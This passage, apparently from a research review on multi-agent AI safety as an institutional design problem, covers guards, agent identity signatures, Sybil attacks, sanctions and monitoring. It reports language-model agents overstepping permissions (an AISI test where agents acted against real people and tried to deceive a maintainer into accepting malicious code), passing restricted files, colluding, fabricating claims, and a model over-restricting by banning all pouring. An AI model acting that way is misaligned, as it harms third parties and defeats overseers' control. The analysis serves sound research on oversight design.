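An agent can also change the information the check relies on. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) gave language models a confidential file that they were not allowed to pass to another organisation without approval. Passing the file on often earned a higher reward than handling it internally. In some runs, an ordinary operation such as relabelling the file also changed its visible permission to "allowed". A guard that relied on the visible permission let through violations in 22 of 96 such runs, 18 of them by one model, DeepSeek V3.2. No violations got through when the guard checked the original restriction and any genuine approvals.

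The better guard blocked forbidden attempts in 51 of its 384 runs, and in 44 of those the model then finished the task by a permitted route. A detailed prompt explaining the rule also led to no violations in 384 runs, but a platform cannot count on an unknown agent to follow a prompt.

### Meaning, intent and unforeseen actions

Norms about meaning or purpose are also hard to enforce by regimentation, because they are hard to check. AMELI can reject a bid for zero units, but if two buyers have secretly agreed to keep the price down, each of their bids may still be valid. Wang and colleagues discuss an agent whose user asks it to send $100 to Bob. The payment is fine if it goes to the user's son, but not if it goes to a new colleague with the same name. Under their rule, the user must confirm any payment to someone who is not a verified family member, which settles the doubt but makes the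 agent wait for an answer.

Fixed rules also block useful actions that the designer did not think of. The robot cannot empty a mug into a bucket if nobody put buckets on its list of things that may get wet. Wang and colleagues also had a language model write rules from general safety guidelines. The model turned a warning about pouring liquids unsafely into a ban on all pouring, including watering plants. In an electronic market, such rules can leave compliant agents less able to protect one another. A buyer that discovers a seller's goods are fake cannot warn other buyers unless the protocol includes a message for doing so.

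Joshi and colleagues allow exceptions. In one of their policies, an agent may export restricted data if it presents an approval from an authority named in the policy. The designer still has to foresee that somebody will need the exception.

### Permissions wider than the task

Designers can also permit too much. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which the UK AI Security Institute measured how well seven language models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, they took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused,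 and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

None of the agents escaped their isolated environment, because the internet access they used was part of the test. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, describes the problem as agents being able to do more than they were meant to have authority to do. The 8% of runs affected is weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere, because AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by permitted means. Most of the 19 actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

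AISI discovered the activity only when its general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing data. It is now adding finer network controls and live monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

A list of approved websites might not have been enough, because much of the activity took place on GitHub, where people share and develop software. An agent may well need to download tools from there, so the filter would have had to allow downloads while blocking new accounts, comments and proposed code changes. These rules would have suited this test, but they would also stop an agent whose legitimate job is to contribute to public software.

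## Tying actions to an agent and its owner

A sanction needs a target, whereas a filter can block a forbidden post without identifying the sender. The program itself is usually a poor target, because software that owns no money can't pay a fine and an owner can replace a deleted copy in seconds. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, point out that AI agents are not legal entities and propose ways to link their actions to a person or company that is. They compare this to the licence plates and registries that connect cars to drivers.

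A sanction does not always have to reach a named person. It can work if the owner loses something hard to replace, such as a deposit or an account with a good reputation.

### How a signed request works

Many web agents identify themselves by a name sent with each request or by a published list of their network addresses. Anyone can copy the name, and several customers of a cloud company may share an address. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a more reliable method, known as Web Bot Auth, which uses a pair of linked codes called keys. The operator produces signatures with the private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to produce one.

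Here is what happens when a price-comparison firm's agent requests a page from a shop:

1. The firm publishes its public key in a directory, a file at a fixed address on its website.
2. The agent lists the facts that the signature will cover. These include the shop's web address, the address of the directory, the times at which the signature starts and expires, and a short code that identifies the key.
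3. The agent computes a signature from these facts and the private key, and sends it with the request.
4. The shop reads the directory's address from the request, fetches the directory and finds the key with the matching code. It can keep a copy for later requests.
5. The shop uses the public key to check the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed the covered facts or signed them with a different private key.
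6. The shop logs the request under the directory's address, which it can later limit or block.

A valid signature shows that somebody with a key published at that address signed those facts. Meunier and Major stress that the signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether it has permission to do what it asks.

Someone can also use a signature to frame a compliant agent. If the signature covers only the basic facts above, it is valid for any request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Someone who intercepts a harmless request to a forum could attach its signature to a forbidden post. The agent can prevent this by also signing a code computed from the content of its post. Meunier and Major leave this optional, since most automated traffic only fetches pages, but a forum that punishes agents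 for their posts should probably require it.

A violator could also trick a site that looks up public keys by their short code alone into blaming a competitor. The violator would first get the site to store the violator's public key, then sign a request with the matching private key while naming the competitor's directory. The site would accept the signature, and the competitor could neither detect nor stop this. Sites therefore have to confirm that a key came from the directory named in the request.

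Signatures would have limited the damage from the exposed login keys that Wiz found on Moltbook. A site that relies on signatures needs to store only public keys, which can't be used to impersonate an agent. An attacker can still steal a private key from the owner. The owner can then remove the matching public key from the directory, but sites will keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until they refresh their copies of the directory, which could take a day with the settings in Meunier and Major's example.

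### Which software, which copy and for whom

Tracing a violation involves identifying the software that acted, the specific running copy, and whoever it acted for. An identifier for one of these may not identify the others. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of two agents that run the same release of a model. A hash of the model is the same for both, so it cannot distinguish them.

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue for identifying each running copy of an AI system, which they call an instance. For a chatbot, an instance is roughly one user's conversation. Two instances of the same system can behave very differently if they have different instructions or if an attacker has hijacked one of them.

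| Question | Possible identifier | Who loses if a forum bans it |
|---|---|---|
| Which software? | hash or version of the model | everyone who uses that release |
| Which running copy? | instance ID | one copy, which the owner can replace |
| For whom? | verified owner | all of that owner's agents |

The best target for enforcement depends on what caused the violation. If a release is faulty, its developer has to fix it. If an attacker has hijacked one copy, stopping that copy is enough, and punishing the owner's other agents would harm compliant ones. An owner who breaks the rules on purpose will start another copy when one is stopped, so the sanction has to apply to the owner.

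Web Bot Auth does not fit neatly into any of these rows, because the signature normally identifies the company that provides the agent. If 10,000 customers use agents from one provider and one customer's agent sends spam, a site that blocks the provider's directory also blocks the other 9,999 customers' agents. A provider can avoid this by giving agents separate keys and directories.

Responsibility is also hard to assign when several agents contribute to one result. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that produces a financial report by having a second agent find company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse them. If the report contains a false figure, the signature of the agent that delivered it does not show where the error arose. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "problem of many hands" and propose agent markets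 with records that auditors can check.

### Identifiers, registries and standards

*IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes an ID with one part for the system and another for the instance. The ID also links to information such as past incidents, and to the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. In one scenario, a user's agent starts several sub-agents with different AI companies, and each makes scam phone calls. When victims complain, investigators follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user.

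Actions can be tied to an agent and its owner this way only if the agent carries an ID. A scammer could run a model privately, or break the link by pasting an old conversation into a new one. A telephone company could refuse calls from agents without IDs, but Chan and colleagues want services in general to give such agents some access, perhaps with lower limits on how often they can act. They warn that relying too heavily on IDs that attackers can copy would lead to false accusations, and that investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

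An ID can also carry certificates, for instance to show that someone regularly reviews the agent's actions. Chan and colleagues describe a discouraging precedent in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. The company TrustARC certified websites' privacy practices but often did not check them, and the paper cites evidence that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

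A registry lists agents and their identifiers in one place. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, has separate registries for agents' identities, feedback from their clients, and outside checks. Fake clients could manipulate the feedback. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, note that the standard gives an agent a lasting identifier but does not establish which person or company is behind it.

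Standards for tying actions to an agent and its owner were still unfinished in late 2026. Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, published the current Web Bot Auth draft on 1 September through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. A related IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), adds a "card" where an agent's operator states its identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect. Another IETF draft, *AI-Auth* (2026), instead identifies running programs within a "trust domain", such as one company's systems.

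Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that agent identity was a recurring theme at the IETF 127 meeting in San Francisco. One joint session included the group behind OAuth, a standard for giving programs access to a user's accounts, and a group that works on identifying running programs. Participants discussed how existing identifiers don't clearly distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it.

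Another session, AUDIT, dealt with tracing what agents do for users across several services. The IETF had declined a request for such a session in July. The IETF's May draft *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) proposes records that together form a verifiable trail of an agent's actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to know whether such frameworks would work at scale, and that still seems right a year later.

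Some communities have taken the blunter approach of banning all non-human agents. W3C's *CCG Atlantic* minutes (2026) record that a group working on digital credentials imposed such a ban on its mailing list so that every message would come from an identifiable person. A complete ban is easy to understand, but it excludes compliant agents along with violators. The same meeting included a demonstration of a system for identifying agents.

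### Why free names burden honest newcomers

Signatures do not stop one owner from using many names. A program can generate thousands of key pairs with very little computation, and a single website can publish them at different addresses. Meunier and Major acknowledge that an agent can abandon one address and set up another. They designed the protocol for honest agents that want sites to recognise them.

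In a Sybil attack, one party uses many false identities, which may be to gain extra votes or a fresh start after a ban. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues cite a fraud in which one person generated music by computer and streamed it from many fake accounts, taking millions of dollars from Spotify. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that without a central authority, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as all participants having similar resources. For example, a network could require each identity to perform a demanding computation, but a party with a hundred times the usual computing power could then maintain a hundred identities.

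Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modeled how free pseudonyms affect cooperation. Players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other gets −1. Everyone can see the past actions taken under each pseudonym. After every round, a share α of the players leave and newcomers replace them.

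With fixed names, a simple rule sustains full cooperation. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the previous round, and they cheat anyone who broke it. A player that cheats gains 1 immediately. In the next round, it must accept −1 instead of the usual 1 to regain good standing, a loss of 2. It leaves before then with probability α, so its expected loss is 2(1 − α). Cheating therefore brings no net gain as long as α is at most one half.

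If agents can change their names freely, a cheater can return as a newcomer and the others will cooperate with it again. It can therefore cheat in every round without losing their cooperation.

Friedman and Resnick's solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. If established players cheat a newcomer once while it cooperates, a cheater that changes its name still loses 2, but so does an honest newcomer. The established player gains only 1, so the pair loses 1 overall. The network punishes every returning violator and every honest newcomer, so the earlier error rates *t* and *q* are both 1 among newcomers.

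Gentler rules are fragile. Under one such rule, all players cooperate until somebody cheats, and then all cheat forever. This sustains full cooperation in theory, but a single mistake or act of vandalism would end it. Friedman and Resnick prove that if a small share of players are malicious or make occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement in a large population achieves substantially more cooperation than making newcomers pay dues.

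The result is a strong reason to attach a software agent's reputation to its owner rather than to each running copy. A copy that exists for one conversation is always a newcomer and disappears before its reputation matters. In the model, this corresponds to an α close to 1, where even fixed names do not prevent cheating.

Another option is to charge an entry fee. This makes a new name costly, so it is less risky to trust newcomers, but it keeps out those with little money or little to gain. Schemes that pay agents in tokens for monitoring have a similar problem, since newcomers start without tokens.

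### When a good name is worth abandoning

In Friedman and Resnick's model, cheating a cooperative partner always brings the same immediate gain. But in a market, an agent with a better reputation attracts more business and so has more to steal. Gatta and colleagues study this trade-off using an agent with two scores, one for how well clients rate it and one for how much evidence supports the rating. Together, the scores determine *v*, the value of the business that clients entrust to the agent in each period.

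An honest agent earns a fee of *fv* per period and decides how much to spend on the quality of its service, which affects its later ratings. An agent that cheats takes *θv* immediately, pays a fixed cost to re-enter the market and starts again with a poor reputation. The agent values a payment in the next period at β times the same payment now. Before subtracting spending on quality, an honest agent whose business stays constant earns fees worth *fv* + β*fv* + β²*fv* + … = *fv*/(1 − β).

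Each extra unit of business therefore adds *θ* to the gain from cheating and *f*/(1 − β) to the value of staying honest. When *θ* is the larger of the two, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting. Gatta and colleagues prove this for reputations that change very slowly.

The next table applies their formula with values from their simulations: *θ* = 0.7, *f* = 0.06, a re-entry cost of 0.05 and a new name that attracts business worth 0.01. It treats reputations as fixed, so the new name's reputation never improves.

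| β | Business (*v*) | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating and restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 0.66 |

When β is 0.90, the agent with little business stays honest and the one with an excellent reputation cheats. When β is 0.95, neither cheats. β is higher when clients arrive more often and would be low for an agent whose owner plans to shut it down soon. A platform that stops checking agents after a long, clean record may therefore stop just when some of them have the most to gain by cheating. When reputations change faster, a better reputation can increase the temptation to cheat in some situations and reduce it in others.

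Gatta and colleagues also compare a cheater that must restart under a new name with one that keeps its name but gets a lower rating. In their simulations, cheating generally benefited the agent in fewer situations when it had to restart, because it lost its long record as well as its rating. Preventing name changes therefore achieves little if the old name keeps most of its value after a violation.

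Requiring agents to post a deposit that they forfeit if they cheat can also discourage cheating. In one set of simulations with β = 0.9, as the deposit rose from zero to 30% of the business entrusted to the agent, the situations in which cheating paid eventually disappeared. But honest agents also have to tie up the money, and in the model, a larger deposit never leads them to improve their service and may lead them to spend less on it.

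The model has not been fitted to real market data, and it assumes that cheating always damages the agent's reputation. If monitors miss some violations, cheating will benefit agents more often than it does in these results.

### The privacy of the people whom agents serve

Requiring every owner to prove their legal identity would make names harder to replace, but it would also expose people who have done nothing wrong. Flanagan contrasts a person who visits several airline websites with one who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer knowing. The instructions reveal far more than the visits do. If services can match an agent's identifier across sites, they may be able to piece such details together without knowing the person's name.

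In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues add that a database linking IDs to user accounts could leak, or a government could force a company to hand it over. Services might also use the information to rank people and unfairly refuse some of them. Traceability can even make compliant agents easier to attack. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, also by Chan and colleagues, explains that leaked activity logs could show attackers which agents are valuable targets and which websites to plant malicious instructions on, because those agents use them.

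Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual person, and against long-lived key identifiers unless strictly necessary. An operator can change its keys regularly while keeping the same directory address. But the agent needs a lasting address to build up a reputation, so sites can still use that address to link its visits.

How much identification a network needs depends on its sanctions. A forum can ban an owner's agents without knowing the owner's name, as long as it can recognise the owner when they return. A victim who wants compensation usually needs a legal identity. For such cases, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al.) suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity and reveal it only when necessary, as internet providers can share customer information in a criminal investigation.

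Friedman and Resnick propose a compromise for communities that they say could not function without some guarantee of anonymity, such as support forums for people with AIDS. A certificate provider would give each person exactly one identifier per community, so nobody could escape a bad reputation there by changing identifiers. Encryption would keep the identifier unconnected to the person's real name, so nobody could be followed outside the community. For software agents, each owner could receive one identifier per forum and use it for all their agents.

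Limiting each owner to one identifier seems the best fit for ordinary forums, where exclusion is the main sanction. It still needs a provider that can reliably tell whether somebody has already received an identifier, which is the kind of central authority that Douceur's result requires. It also makes mistaken bans more harmful, because a compliant owner banned by mistake is as unable to return under another identifier as a violator is.

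## Sanctions that make violation unprofitable

A network that can link a violation to an agent or its owner can try to impose a penalty larger than the gain from the violation. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) traces this approach to Becker's work on the economics of crime.

### How large the loss must be

Suppose an agent gains *g* from a violation, the network detects the violation with probability *p*, and the agent loses *L* if detected. The agent keeps the gain either way, so the violation is worth *g* − *pL* on average. An agent that weighs its payoffs has no reason to violate the norm if *pL* ≥ *g*. With a gain of 2 and a 10% chance of detection, the loss must be at least 20.

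An agent may be able to avoid most of that loss by changing its identity. If a new identity costs 5, an agent facing a fine of 20 will abandon the old one and pay 5 instead. No sanction can then cost it more than 5, so detection must reach 40% (the gain of 2 per violation ÷ 5). At 10% detection, the agent commits ten violations on average before the network catches it, which bring in 20, compared with the 5 it pays for a new identity.

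A deposit raises this limit because the network already holds the money. If every agent deposits 15 when it registers, a violator loses the 15 and pays another 5 for a new identity, so 10% detection is enough again.

As with the earlier measure of protection, mistaken sanctions raise these figures. If the network wrongly sanctions 2% of permitted actions, the required loss rises from 20 to 25. At that error rate, if a new identity costs 5, the network must detect at least 42% of violations.

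Detecting a violation often takes several steps, and a good monitor can fix only some of them. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) simulated a town of ten language-model agents that could rob, punch or intimidate one another. Intimidation gained an agent 80 points of influence, and a proven report took away 210. Agents reported about a third of crimes, so even when a signed record proved every genuine report, the expected loss from intimidation was only about 69 points, less than the gain. Agents would have had to report 38% of cases to cancel the gain, or 78% with witness evidence, which proved 48.6% of intimidation reports.

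Harsher penalties can also weaken detection. In the basic inspection game, inspectors pay to look for violations and earn a reward for each one they find. If a harsher penalty makes violations rare, inspecting stops being worthwhile and violations return, so in the long run the penalty doesn't change how common they are. *Finite Population Dynamics* finds that penalties can reduce violations in finite populations, but that moderate penalties carry the greatest risk of violators taking over. Using a model of AI training, Hochberg (2026) shows in *Fixed or just hidden?* that imperfectly enforced penalties can favour hidden violations over open ones.

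### What each sanction takes away

| Sanction | What the violator loses | How it might escape | What a mistake does to a compliant agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | money, after the violation | refuse to pay and leave | costs it money, which a refund can restore |
| Forfeited deposit | money it has already handed over | no easy way | same, and every agent must tie up money |
| Suspension | income for a fixed period | work under another identity | costs it income and perhaps customers |
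| Lost standing | future business | start again under a new name | leaves it trading, but with fewer customers |
| Removal | everything its identity was worth | return under a new identity | costs it the same |

Fines, forfeited deposits and lost standing change behaviour only if the agent or its owner responds to the loss. Suspension and removal also stop the agent from acting, at least under its current identity, so they can protect others from a faulty or hijacked agent that does not respond to penalties.

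A fine can be smaller if it goes to the victim instead of the platform. In the earlier payoff table, a violator received 1.5 and its compliant victim received 0. If the platform keeps the fine, closing this gap takes a fine of 1.5 and leaves both agents with 0. If the victim receives it, a fine of 0.75 is enough and leaves both with 0.75. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) includes a similar rule in a simulated market, where an agent that breaks a signed contract pays its victim 6, twice the value of one traded unit. Compensation protects compliant agents better than a fine paid to the platform, but it gives agents a reason to make false accusations.

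### Mistakes and graduated sanctions

Some violations are mistakes. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language models acted as customers and suppliers under contracts they could break. A preliminary automated analysis of their reasoning classified 93.6% of the customers' breaches and 55.6% of the suppliers' as deliberate.

Graduated sanctions start small and grow with repeated violations. This helps because a persistent violator usually triggers more alarms than a compliant agent. In the earlier example, a compliant agent acts 50 times under a monitor with a 2% false positive rate and independent errors. Suppose a violator also acts 50 times and the monitor catches 10% of its actions. The network could remove agents at the first alarm or wait for the third.

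| Rule | Violators removed | Compliant agents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove at the first alarm | 99% | 64% |
| Remove at the third alarm | 89% | 8% |

Waiting for a third alarm spares most compliant agents but gives violators more time. A persistent violator commits 30 violations on average before the third alarm, compared with 10 before the first. If the first two alarms bring only warnings, an agent can violate the norm until the second alarm and then comply. On average, it gains 40 from 20 violations and loses nothing. The early steps therefore need to carry a penalty, such as a small fine. Graduated sanctions also depend on lasting identities, since an agent can reset its count by taking a new name.

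A network can instead tolerate a certain number of complaints. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where the platform cannot check sellers' claims and sees only buyers' complaints. Some satisfied buyers complain by mistake, so penalising every complaint would lower honest sellers' reputations. The paper's rule penalises only complaints above the rate expected from such mistakes. The platform estimates this rate from the sellers with the fewest complaints, which works as long as nearly honest sellers are the largest group.

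The penalty per excess complaint also rises with a seller's reputation, because buyers check trusted sellers less carefully. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, a seller with a perfect reputation lost about 4.6 times as much per excess complaint as one with no reputation. Honest sellers lost no sales under the rule. But the platform has to assume how quickly buyers become less careful as reputation rises, because it cannot see which buyers a seller has misled.

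### Whether language models respond to sanctions

The condition *pL* ≥ *g* assumes that agents weigh gains against losses, which language models do unreliably. *Law in Silico* (2025) found that simulated agents committed fewer crimes when told of harsher punishments. But *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that the wording of a sanction could change behaviour even when its size stayed the same, whereas an agent that cared only about its payoff would ignore the wording. In a game about contributing to a common fund, some models contributed most when the instructions called the sanction a "punishment" rather than a "deduction", "fee" or loss of "points".

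Being sanctioned may have little effect on an agent. In one of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' experiments, an agent called Anchor committed 233 of 272 crimes and received 54 of 57 sanctions. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. This does not disprove the deterrence condition, because the most common crime was still profitable. But Anchor had instructions to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report as more conflict instead of a penalty, so a larger sanction might not have stopped it.

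The other nine agents committed 28 crimes when reports depended on witnesses and 11 when a signed record supplied proof. Certain proof may have deterred them, but they had also read in their instructions that every reported crime would be proven, so the announcement alone could explain the difference. Reporting also harmed agents it was meant to protect, as offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

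Yang and colleagues found a stronger response, but it depended on a prompt. Sellers instructed to be honest still had fabrication rates of 63–80% under competitive pressure. They fabricated much less when false claims reduced their sales and they received a short prompt, after their reputation fell, to reconsider what might have caused the drop. Stating the reputation rule in advance did not produce the same self-correction. A platform can send such a prompt, but it cannot make another owner's agent take it into account.

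The deterrence condition may therefore fit owners better than their agents. An owner that loses a deposit can rewrite the agent's instructions or switch it off, even if the agent never reacts to fines.

### Testing sanctions against collusion

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether public rules with monitoring and sanctions could stop language models from colluding. They used a Cournot duopoly, a standard economic model in which two firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. The firms sold two products over many rounds. They could not message each other, but they saw past quantities, prices and profits, and kept notes on their strategies. They could collude by dividing the market, with each firm leaving one product mostly to the other.

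In an invented example, one firm makes product A for $40 and product B for $50, the other has the reverse costs, and each product's price is $100 minus the number of units sold. If the firms compete, each earns about $722 per round. If they collude, each sells only the product it makes for less, and earns $900 by selling 30 units at $70. Collusion therefore earns each firm an extra $178 per round. A fine of 35% of profits would cost a colluding firm $315, so the chance of a fine in each round must be at least 56% to make collusion unprofitable. A fine of 100% lowers the required chance to 20%.

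The experiment compared three regimes. With no governance, the firms were instructed only to maximise long-run profit. With written principles, their prompts also prohibited collusion and market division. Under public rules with sanctions, one program checked market data for signs of collusion, and another issued warnings, fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profits, and temporary suspensions. Each firm received a notice every round with its status, any penalties and advice on how to recover. Firms that divided the market less could earn credits to reduce their fines.

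Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs, with 15 runs per pair under each regime. They scored collusion from 0 to 4, based on how much more specialised the firms were and how much more concentrated the market was than under ordinary competition.

| | No governance | Written principles | Public rules with sanctions |
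|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The sanctions regime lowered the mean score for all six pairs. Written principles lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 for two Grok-4 Fast firms but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for two GPT-5 Mini firms.

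These results are good evidence that the whole package changed the firms' behaviour, but weaker evidence that it restored competition, because the monitor and the final score used the same measures of specialisation and concentration. The notices to penalised firms also included advice to diversify across products, which a firm could follow to improve its score while still restricting its total output. Profits fell, but the fines may account for some of that fall.

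The experiment also cannot show whether the firms responded to the size of the sanctions or to the advice, because they received both together. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state the deterrence condition but do not estimate the chance of detection or the expected loss needed to test it. Firms in the experiment also could not escape a fine by returning under another name.

These runs did little to test whether compliant agents are protected, because the victims of collusion were buyers and no run included a firm designed to compete honestly. The programs issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, acting in 81 of the 90 runs. Of the 43 runs that ended with only mild signs of collusion, at least 34 included a warning or a fine. These sanctions may have corrected the firms early, or some may have been mistakes.

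Ng and Shen adapted this graduated system for a market of 18 DeepSeek-V3 traders and compared it with seven other arrangements, including a complaints court and sanctions that traders paid to impose. A neutral mediator performed best. It could carry out both sides of a trade, so neither trader could take the other's goods without delivering its own. The strongest attack they found reduced honest traders' gains by 13.3% but did not make the market collapse. Where a platform can carry out an exchange itself, doing so looks safer than relying on punishment afterwards.

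### Who checks the enforcer

A central enforcer can use sanctions against the agents that the sanctions are supposed to protect. Yan and colleagues divide enforcement into five roles: detecting actions that a norm covers, judging them and choosing a sanction, applying the sanction, checking whether it worked, and revising the rules. A platform that performs all five roles can spare its own agents and punish its competitors' agents.

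Hyland-Wood and colleagues studied this problem by dividing their town's agents among three organisations. One organisation hosted the platform, blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged all reports. In five runs where it was honest, no crimes occurred. In another five runs, the researchers programmed it to let its own agents commit crimes, delete the evidence and file false reports. Its agents committed 71 crimes, and it upheld none of the 42 complaints about them. It upheld all 55 false reports, each of which led to an innocent agent being punished.

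The agents did not correct the problem themselves. Agents in the other two organisations kept complaining, and did so more often on day two, even though every earlier complaint had failed. No agent proposed removing the cheating organisation's agents.

The alternative was a shared record that each organisation checked for itself. An action took effect only if every organisation except the agent's own accepted it, and an agent was convicted only if every organisation except its own found the crime in the record. The same cheating then led to no crimes and no false convictions.

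Hyland-Wood and colleagues, two of whom also designed the underlying protocol, acknowledge that this outcome follows from the design. They did not test other ways to cheat. Under these rules, one dishonest organisation could block its competitors' permitted actions by refusing to accept them, and two organisations working together could convict an innocent agent belonging to the third.

*Institutional AI* uses separate programs for detection and punishment. It also publishes the rules and keeps a permanent log of sanctions, so outsiders can check whether the enforcer followed its own rules. The experiment tested this system only with an honest operator, and a published log helps less if the operator can omit events.

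Other proposals separate power more fully but have less evidence. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) divides authority among setting rules, carrying out tasks and judging the results. Its worked example of an international payment illustrates the design but does not test it.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) describes a similar plan in which agents make the working rules, software applies them and people judge disputes. Owners stake money that they can lose if their agents misbehave. Each panel has at least five adjudicators, who also stake money, and a two-thirds majority can take an adjudicator's stake. Ruan and Zhang planned experiments with up to 1,000 agents but reported only five-agent pilots, which showed that the experiments were feasible.

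They estimate that bribing enough adjudicators would cost at least 67–80% of the value of the disputed project, and call such bribery irrational. But at that minimum price, a briber that could take the whole value would still profit. The design also assumes that the system's own administrative agents are trustworthy. It has no defence left if the adjudicators are corrupt and most of the agents making the rules are hostile.

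*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measures how dividing duties affects security and usefulness, but it studies agents with special access to systems, not agents of competing owners on an open network. It warns that separation fails if agents can approve one another's requests. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes a reference model with three separate powers, which likewise works only if those powers don't collude. The model also requires independent evidence about the agent being judged, because even an honest judge can reach a false verdict if that agent supplies false information.

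## Paying agents to monitor one another

Agents that monitor one another do not have to trust a single enforcer. But monitoring takes time and computing power, and most of the benefit goes to others. If one agent on a forum of 1,000 checks posts for spam, the other 999 get a cleaner forum without doing any work, so each agent does best if the others do the checking. In this second-order free-rider problem, an agent can follow every norm and still leave enforcement to others.

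### Punishing agents that do not punish

In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod published a simple model of this problem, which *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) rebuilt. Twenty agents get repeated chances to violate a norm. A violation gains the violator 3 points and takes 1 from every other agent. An agent that sees the violation can give up 2 points to take 9 from the violator. If this prevents one later violation, the punisher has given up 2 points to save itself 1, while the other 18 agents save 1 each and give up nothing.

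Each agent has a boldness, the highest risk of being seen at which it will still violate the norm, and a vengefulness, the probability that it punishes a violation it sees. Agents with high payoffs leave more copies in the next generation, with occasional random changes. Punishing lowers an agent's own payoff, so vengefulness tends to fall. Boldness then rises and the norm collapses, as it did in nearly all of Galan and Izquierdo's 1,000 runs.

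Axelrod's answer was a metanorm, a norm about enforcing another norm. Agents must also punish anyone who sees a violation and doesn't punish the violator, again losing 2 points to take away 9. In Axelrod's five runs of 100 generations, the original norm survived every time. Galan and Izquierdo ran the same model 1,000 times for a million generations each and found that the norm usually collapses in the end.

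The norm collapses because violations become too rare. When boldness is very low, agents violate the norm only when others are unlikely to notice, and others are then also unlikely to notice a failure to punish. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of seeing a violation, and the same chance of seeing another agent let it pass. An agent that lets it pass expects to lose at most 1.62 (18 × 0.01 × 9), less than the 2 it would lose by punishing. Vengefulness therefore declines, and boldness later recovers. When Galan and Izquierdo raised the gain from a violation from 3 to 10, the norm lasted in almost all runs, because the larger gain led to more violations and so gave agents more chances to catch those that failed to punish.

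The metanorm also leads to a regress. Punishing a non-punisher lowers the punisher's score by 2 as well, so agents would rather leave that to others too. Axelrod's model doesn't address this because it uses one level of vengefulness for both kinds of punishment. *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* separates them and finds that the willingness to punish non-punishers evolves towards its minimum. A further norm could require agents to punish those who neglect the metanorm, but enforcing that norm would also lower the enforcer's score.

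Agents on a real network also see only some of the others. In *Norm Establishment via Metanorms in Network Topologies*, Mahmoud, Keppens and colleagues arranged 51 agents in a ring where each could observe and punish only its neighbours. The agents failed to establish the norm when each had two neighbours. They punished more reliably as the number of neighbours grew, up to about 30. When each agent had six neighbours, increasing the population to 1,001 made no difference, which is encouraging for large networks. However, these runs lasted only 1,000 steps, and they may be misleading, as Axelrod's short runs were.

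### Whether language models pay to punish

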